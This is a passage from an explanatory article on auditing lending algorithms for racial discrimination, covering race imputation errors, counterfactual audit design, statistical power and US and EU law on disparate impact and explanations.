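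That range probably includes many surnames, because Black and white Americans share a lot of them, largely as a legacy of slavery. The census surname files also omit many minority surnames because they are rare, as *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out. *STRATA* (2025) reports that the method has an overall error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters and often misclassifies minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as white.

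### What do random errors do to a gap?

Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and 20% of each labelled group actually belongs to the other. If the errors are random, the approval rates by label are

- labelled white: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%
- labelled Black: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 70% = 62%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

Random labelling errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. If the auditor instead mislabels 20% of each *actual* group and 10% of applicants are Black, only 31% of the people labelled Black are Black, and the 10-point gap shrinks to 2.8 points.

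Xin and colleagues derived the general rule for regressions, which auditors use to compare several groups while adjusting for other factors. In the simplest case, with no adjustments and random errors, the expected estimate for label j is

$$\tilde\beta_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\beta_k$$

where β_k is the true average for group k, and w_jk is the share of people labelled j who belong to group k. Each estimate is a weighted mixture of the true group effects. Since the largest group usually supplies many of the mislabelled people, it pulls the other estimates towards its own.

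They tested this on 1,851,858 registered voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes, all of whom had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender. The premiums assumed the same car, driving record and credit for everyone, so racial differences could come only from ZIP code, age or gender.

Imputing race from first names, surnames and ZIP codes labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. To isolate the effect of these labelling errors, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported race, then compared the groups by imputed race. The gap fell to $1.71, as the formula predicts.

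With the actual premiums, however, the imputed gap was $3.42, or 29% too large. After they adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, it was still too large, at $2.27 instead of $1.74. Imputation exaggerated the gap for Black voters in every comparison that used actual premiums, although they emphasise in the abstract that it shrinks gaps. For Asian voters, imputation shrank the unadjusted gap from $2.04 to $1.77.

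The errors varied with the racial makeup of the ZIP code. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the state average, the imputation added about 22 surplus Black labels. (The published formula defines the error in the opposite direction, but the published totals fit only the direction given here.) Premiums also depended on ZIP code, so a person's address influenced both the race label and the premium.

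### When the label and the classifier share a proxy

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example. A lender approves everyone in a high-income neighbourhood and nobody in a low-income one. The first has 70 residents of race *a* and 30 of race *b*, and the second has the reverse, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority race would measure a gap of 100 points. If 30% of the labels were still wrong, but at random, the measured gap would be 16 points.

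The same problem arises with the lender that penalises the marked neighbourhood if an auditor labels everyone there Black and everyone else white. In the table, the random errors produce labelled groups with the same racial mix as the neighbourhood labels do. Incomes again follow the same bell curve in both races. Burden is measured in standard deviations of income, with neighbourhood held fixed.

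| Labels | Gap in approval rates | Gap in burden |
|---|---|---|
| True race | 26 points | 0.82 |
| Random errors | 14 points | 0.49 |
| Neighbourhood | 48 points | 1.26 |

An auditor can avoid hard labels by weighting applicants, so that someone with a 57% probability of being Black counts as 57% of a Black applicant and 43% of a white one. This gives the correct gap of 26 points here, because race has no further connection with approval once the neighbourhood is known. It would stop working if, for example, Black residents also earned less than their white neighbours. In practice, weighting tends to understate gaps. On small-business loan applications from 2017 to 2019, it gave a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 when researchers inferred race from photographs.

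Regression relies on the opposite assumption, that surname and address are unrelated to approval once race is known. Suppose the approval rate is 68% for surnames whose bearers are 20% Black, and 62% for surnames whose bearers are 80% Black. A straight line through those points reaches 70% for a surname with no Black bearers and 60% for one with only Black bearers, which recovers the true 10-point gap. The same method applied to the lender's two neighbourhoods gives a 91-point gap and a Black approval rate below zero, because living in the marked neighbourhood lowers the score directly.

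Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), who are affiliated with the company Stratyfy, therefore leave out the address in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, ordinary weighting had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates. Combining regression with surname-only race probabilities, adjusted for income, cut this to 2.2 points. Leaving out the address makes the estimate less precise, since surnames alone carry less information. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, also rely on surnames but allow for effects of location. Their method reduced error by up to 84% in a test on party registration in North Carolina.

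An auditor who doesn't trust either assumption can report a range for the gap in approval rates. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows how to calculate the narrowest range the data allow. If the auditor of the neighbourhood lender knows only each area's approval rate and racial mix, the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 50 percentage points. That range is very wide, but even at its low end the lender approves Black applicants less often.

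### Imputed race in a counterfactual audit

None of these studies tested a counterfactual audit, but imputation errors can affect such an audit at two points. The first is when the auditor chooses whom to compare. As the table shows, neighbourhood labels overstate the gap in burden by about half, while random errors understate it by 40%.

Counterfactual audits also look mainly at rejected applicants, for whom the usual race probabilities are wrong. If 40% of all applicants with a certain surname are Black, about 50% of the rejected ones are Black, because the neighbourhood lender rejects Black applicants more often. One solution is to use all applicants to estimate each group's rejection rate and average distance from approval, counting approved people as zero. Dividing the average distance by the rejection rate then gives the average distance for the group's rejected applicants.

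The imputed race of a changed profile can also be wrong. When the search moves the applicant with the invented surname out of the marked neighbourhood, the imputed probability of being Black falls from 89% to 22%. The audit records a switch from Black to white, although moving does not change a person's race. Some of the switching gap may therefore come from the imputation formula's use of addresses.

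Training a sensitive-feature classifier on imputed race labels doesn't correct the errors in those labels, because the classifier learns the rule that produced them. If the labels are based only on neighbourhood, the classifier can predict them perfectly and appear to identify race accurately, even though 43% of the people it labels Black are white. The auditor would need self-reported race for at least some applicants to discover the mistake.

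## How should an audit be designed?

An auditor with access to the classifier, race labels and a search program must still make many choices, most of which can change the result. The steps below are ordered to make it harder for the auditor to adjust the method after seeing the results.

1. State the claim to be tested. "The lender approves Black applicants less often" and "the neighbourhood input lowers Black applicants' scores" need different evidence, and "Bea would have got the loan if she had been white" also needs a choice of counterpart. The claim should define the favourable decision too. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders set interest rates as well as deciding whether to lend. A lender could therefore approve two groups equally often and charge one of them more.

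2. Secure query access and race labels. The auditor should rerun a sample of past applications to check that this really is the classifier making the decisions, and record its version, because lenders routinely retrain their models. The auditor also needs a plan for errors in the race labels.

3. Measure the gaps in outcomes. This shows how large a difference there is to explain, and it doesn't depend on any choice about counterfactuals. The auditor should name the measure beforehand, since a classifier often can't satisfy several fairness measures at once and anyone can pick the one that suits them.

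4. Test whether the inputs predict race. If no combination of inputs is related to race, the decisions can't be either. If some are, the best predictors become the suspected proxies.

5. Fix the distance function, the generator and the thresholds in writing. The document should include the number of counterfactuals per person, the smallest group the auditor will report on, and the size of difference that counts as a finding. It should also switch off any rule that keeps counterfactuals realistic. Goethals and colleagues imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women short. A search restricted to realistic women would never return "you would have been hired if you were taller", which is exactly what the auditor needs to see.

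6. Force changes to the suspected proxies, and also search freely. Forcing finds effects that the distance function would hide, while a free search can turn up inputs nobody suspected.

7. Compare the groups. A white applicant in the marked neighbourhood loses as many points as a Black one, so individual results don't show which group the input hurts more.

8. Repeat the search with other distance functions and generators. If a finding appears under only one of them, it may be a product of the method.

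9. Examine whether each flagged input is justified. Goethals and colleagues repeat an example in which height may be a valid criterion for hiring firefighters but is probably just a proxy for gender when hiring a chief executive.

10. Report the uncertainty, along with every test the auditor ran, including those that found nothing.

### The protocol applied to the neighbourhood lender

The lender again scores applicants as 0.3 × income − 0.6 × N. Incomes follow the same bell curve in both groups, and 10% of applicants are Black. The searches in the table divide squared changes by the variance.

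| Test | Black applicants | White applicants | Does it reveal the neighbourhood effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that change when recorded race changes | 0% | 0% | No |
| Approval rate | 21% | 48% | Shows a gap, but not the cause |
| Share living in the marked neighbourhood | 60% | 5% | Shows a link with race, but not that the lender uses it |
| Rejected applicants whose nearest counterfactual changes neighbourhood, with variances from the lender's data | 4% | 0.5% | Barely |
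| The same search, with variances from equal numbers of Black and white applicants | 34% | 4% | Yes |
| Rejected applicants whom the lender would approve at a lower income if they lived elsewhere | 75% | 9% | Yes |

Step 4 can go wrong if the auditor looks only at accuracy. A sensitive-feature classifier using these inputs would be right 91.5% of the time, barely better than the 90% it would get by calling everyone white. Its AUC of 0.78, well above the 0.5 of random guessing, better shows how much the neighbourhood reveals about race.

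The free search nearly clears this lender. In a random sample of 1,000 applicants, the lender would reject about 79 Black applicants, and the neighbourhood would appear in the nearest counterfactual for only three of them. An auditor who had decided to ignore differences below five percentage points would report nothing. Taking the variances from a balanced sample raises the difference to about 30 points, although the classifier is the same, so the auditor would catch the mistake at step 8.

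The auditor can detect this without a distance function by forcing the change in step 6. For everyone in the marked neighbourhood, moving out lowers the income the lender requires by two standard deviations. If the auditor counts the effect as zero for people who live elsewhere, the average effect is 1.2 standard deviations for Black applicants and 0.1 for white applicants.

### Is the neighbourhood input justified?

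To justify the neighbourhood penalty, the lender would have to show that neighbourhood helps to predict repayment among people with the same income, but it has very few repayment records from the marked neighbourhood. Out of every 10,000 applicants, about 1,050 live there, and the lender approves about 24 of them, all with very high incomes. The penalty has therefore kept the lender from collecting the evidence needed to test whether it is justified. An auditor might look for repayment data from a lender that doesn't use the penalty, or ask this lender to approve a random sample of applicants just below the threshold.

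The audit must also measure accuracy against repayment rather than past decisions. If the lender trained its formula to copy biased loan officers, removing N would make the copy less accurate, but that would not justify using N.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, the law article which recommends dropping proxies when this doesn't reduce accuracy, also proposes a rule for choosing between models. If two models are equally accurate, the lender should use the one whose inputs have the least total proxy power. Where removing a proxy slightly reduces accuracy, the article suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power so that courts don't have to argue over small differences in measurement. This still leaves the hard case of an input that predicts both race and repayment well.

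The auditor should run the protocol again after any change the lender makes. In a 2023 experiment on school pupils' marks, Goethals and colleagues found that removing gender from the inputs widened the gap in favourable predictions between boys and girls from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points. The girls had higher marks on average, but more of them went to the school with lower marks, and the classifier relied on the pupil's school. Removing school as well reduced the gap to 6.6 points, still larger than at the start.

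### How many people does an audit need?

Call the share of people whose decision changes when the auditor changes one input the flip rate. If the auditor measures a flip rate p on n people, its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An audit of a small group gives only a rough estimate of how often decisions flip. If 4 out of 40 decisions flip, a 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 4% to 23%. If 100 out of 1,000 flip, it runs from about 8% to 12%. Even if none of the 40 decisions flips, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, so finding no flips in a small group is weak evidence that the group is treated fairly.

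An audit needs enough people in each group, because a large group doesn't make up for a small one. The difference between the flip rates of 40 rejected Black applicants and 1,000 rejected white applicants has a standard error of 4.8 points if both rates are 10%, and adding more white applicants can't reduce it below 4.7. The auditor needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 20%. Goethals and colleagues left the German credit data out of their experiments because too few people in each group had a bad outcome.

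Generating more counterfactuals per person doesn't make the audit's estimates much more precise. Suppose an auditor generates 100 approved counterfactuals for each of 40 people, and the racial group switches in all of them for four people and in none for the rest. Treating these as 4,000 independent results would give the 10% switch rate a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which is ten times too small. To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor should resample people, keeping each person's counterfactuals together.

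Oversampling, which means deliberately including more people from the small group, makes the comparison between groups more precise. A random sample of 1,000 of the neighbourhood lender's applicants contains about 79 rejected Black applicants and 471 rejected white ones. A sample of 500 Black and 500 white applicants contains about 393 and 262. With flip rates around 10%, this reduces the standard error of the difference in flip rates from 3.6 percentage points to 2.4. The auditor must then reweight the groups before reporting any figure for all applicants together. Copying existing records, or inventing similar ones, adds no information about real people.

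### Black women and other combinations

An audit can also miss disparities that affect people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose half of each racial group are women, and a lender approves 60% of Black men, 40% of Black women, 49% of white men and 51% of white women. If 10% of applicants are Black, the approval rate is about 50% for Black applicants, white applicants, men and women. An auditor who compared race and gender separately would find almost no gap, even though Black women were approved only two-thirds as often as Black men.

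Goethals and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations for Black women, as a separate group, with everyone else's. When a classifier receives race and gender, the auditor should also change both together, because changing only one might not alter the decision. Groups defined by both race and gender are even smaller, which makes estimates less precise. With 20 rejected Black women, a 10% flip rate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which combinations matter most and recruit enough people for them.

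### What if the auditor runs many tests?

Suppose a lender uses 50 inputs and none of them affects the racial groups differently. If the auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level, two or three will look suspicious by chance on average, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 92% if the tests are independent. Repeating the tests for different subgroups, distance functions and generators soon raises the number of tests into the thousands.

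A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 inputs is tested at 0.1%. With 40 Black and 1,000 white applicants, a difference in flip rates would then have to exceed about 16 points to be significant, compared with 9.5 for a single test. This makes real effects in small groups very hard to find. It's probably better to use half of the data to pick out a few suspicious inputs and test only those on the other half. The auditor should use the searches in step 8 to check the chosen method, and shouldn't report whichever one gives the most striking result.

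Searching can also make a real gap go away. Some fairness measures subtract the part of a gap that an "explanatory" input accounts for, and Goethals and colleagues tried one from 2013 on their ten invented pupils, where the classifier passes 40% of boys and 20% of girls. The unexplained gap depends entirely on the input:

| Explanatory input | Unexplained gap (percentage points against girls) |
|---|---|
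| None | 20 |
| Hobby | 0 |
| School | −13 |
| IQ | 37 |

No boy in the data shares a hobby with any girl, so hobby explains the whole gap between boys and girls even though the classifier doesn't use it. A developer who could choose the explanatory input after seeing the results could report no bias, or even bias against boys. Goethals and colleagues cite earlier researchers who want the law or outside experts to determine which inputs may count as explanatory.

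### Who should generate the explanations?

There is the same freedom in choosing a counterfactual explanation, because a rejection usually has many true ones. Barocas and colleagues give the example of two lenders that each scale inputs by their own training data. One treats a $5,000 rise in income as equivalent to another year in the job, while the other uses $10,000. The lenders could give the same applicant different explanations, and nothing outside the data determines which scale is right.

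Barocas and colleagues also warn that explanations which look for the easiest change could conceal that a decision largely depended on race, and leave applicants believing that the outcome was within their control. They compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give when they refuse credit, usually no more than four. Under one method in the official guidance, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. (It isn't clear that lenders really use this method.)

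For the applicant in the marked neighbourhood who is 0.8 short, the two approaches disagree:

- The nearest counterfactual says that the applicant needed an income 2.67 standard deviations higher.
- By the principal-reasons method, neighbourhood put the applicant 0.54 points below average and income only 0.20 points below, so neighbourhood is the main reason.

Both statements are true. A lender that wanted to avoid awkward questions about neighbourhood would prefer to give the first. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision-makers at least to disclose how they generate explanations.

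Disclosure would help an applicant, but an auditor should generate the explanations independently. Goethals and colleagues argue that a developer who can choose which explanations to give has considerable freedom to hide bias. They compared their own method, which tries every input, with NICE, a published program that searches for counterfactuals. The overall patterns were mostly the same, but their method was better at finding every case in which changing the protected attribute alone reversed the decision.

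The auditor should also check an explanation against the actual decision, as a case from Austria shows. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer indicated very good credit standing, and the Austrian court noted that this seemed to contradict the assessment behind the refusal. In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the actual result, and that this included explaining any difference between the two results.

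A February 2025 judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

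A right to an explanation helps someone contest a refusal, but it doesn't replace an audit. The right covers the decision about that person, not a comparison between racial groups, and the company still writes the explanation. A company could truthfully describe the effect of a higher income and leave out the effect of a different address.

### What is a finding worth in law?

A claim of direct discrimination (called disparate treatment in the United States) needs evidence that race was the reason for the treatment. If a classifier receives race as an input and changing only that input reverses its decision, that is strong evidence. If a lender's classifier doesn't receive race, changing an applicant's neighbourhood shows that this input lowers scores, but not why the lender chose to use it.

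A finding can still support an inference about the lender's motives if the input it identifies predicts race well but repayment badly. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* quotes a line from a 1993 Supreme Court opinion, that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews. There is so little other reason to tax yarmulkes that a court may presume an intent to target Jews. Intent is harder to infer from the use of neighbourhood, since a lender can usually offer some economic reason for it.

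Intent has mattered more in American credit law since July 2026, when the rule removing the effects test came into force. Using a neutral criterion as a proxy is still illegal, but according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the new official commentary covers only criteria that a lender designed or applied with intent to discriminate. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), by the law firm Venable, reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A counterfactual audit can't supply direct evidence of intent, but it might show investigators which input to ask about.

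The legal dispute is mainly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the act never refers to the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The bureau also worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Opponents point to a Senate report from when Congress extended the act to race in 1976, which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices.

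The Supreme Court has never decided the question under this act. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in May 2026, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend it while the case proceeds. Written arguments continue until 12 January 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

Disparate-impact claims still matter for home loans because the Supreme Court recognised them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts the largest effects on credit cards, personal loans and other lending outside that act, although some states allow claims there too. Other federal agencies have also been retreating from disparate impact since an executive order in April 2025 directed them to. The Department of Justice (2025)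 removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, effective 10 December 2025. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to withdraw its disparate-impact rules and leave such questions under the Fair Housing Act to the courts.

A counterfactual audit suits claims of indirect discrimination or disparate impact fairly well, where the law allows them. The approval rates of 21% and 48% show the disadvantage to Black applicants. The forced change shows that the use of neighbourhood as an input is the practice responsible, and it measures the effect.

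The lender can then try to justify the input. Under the former effects test, it had to show a legitimate business need that it couldn't reasonably meet by means with less disparate impact. According to the old commentary, a minimum income for an overdraft would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness, so a lender that used only income might have had a good defence despite a large racial gap. British law also lets the lender justify the rule. Under both tests, justification depends on evidence that the auditor can help collect, but the auditor can't decide alone whether that evidence is sufficient.

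American courts generally leave it to the claimant to find the less disparate alternative. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* would keep that arrangement because lenders have little incentive to search hard, but only if claimants get data on which to test their alternatives. A claimant who knows that the neighbourhood input is responsible for the disparity can propose a formula retrained without it and ask the court to compare how well that formula and the lender's predict repayment.
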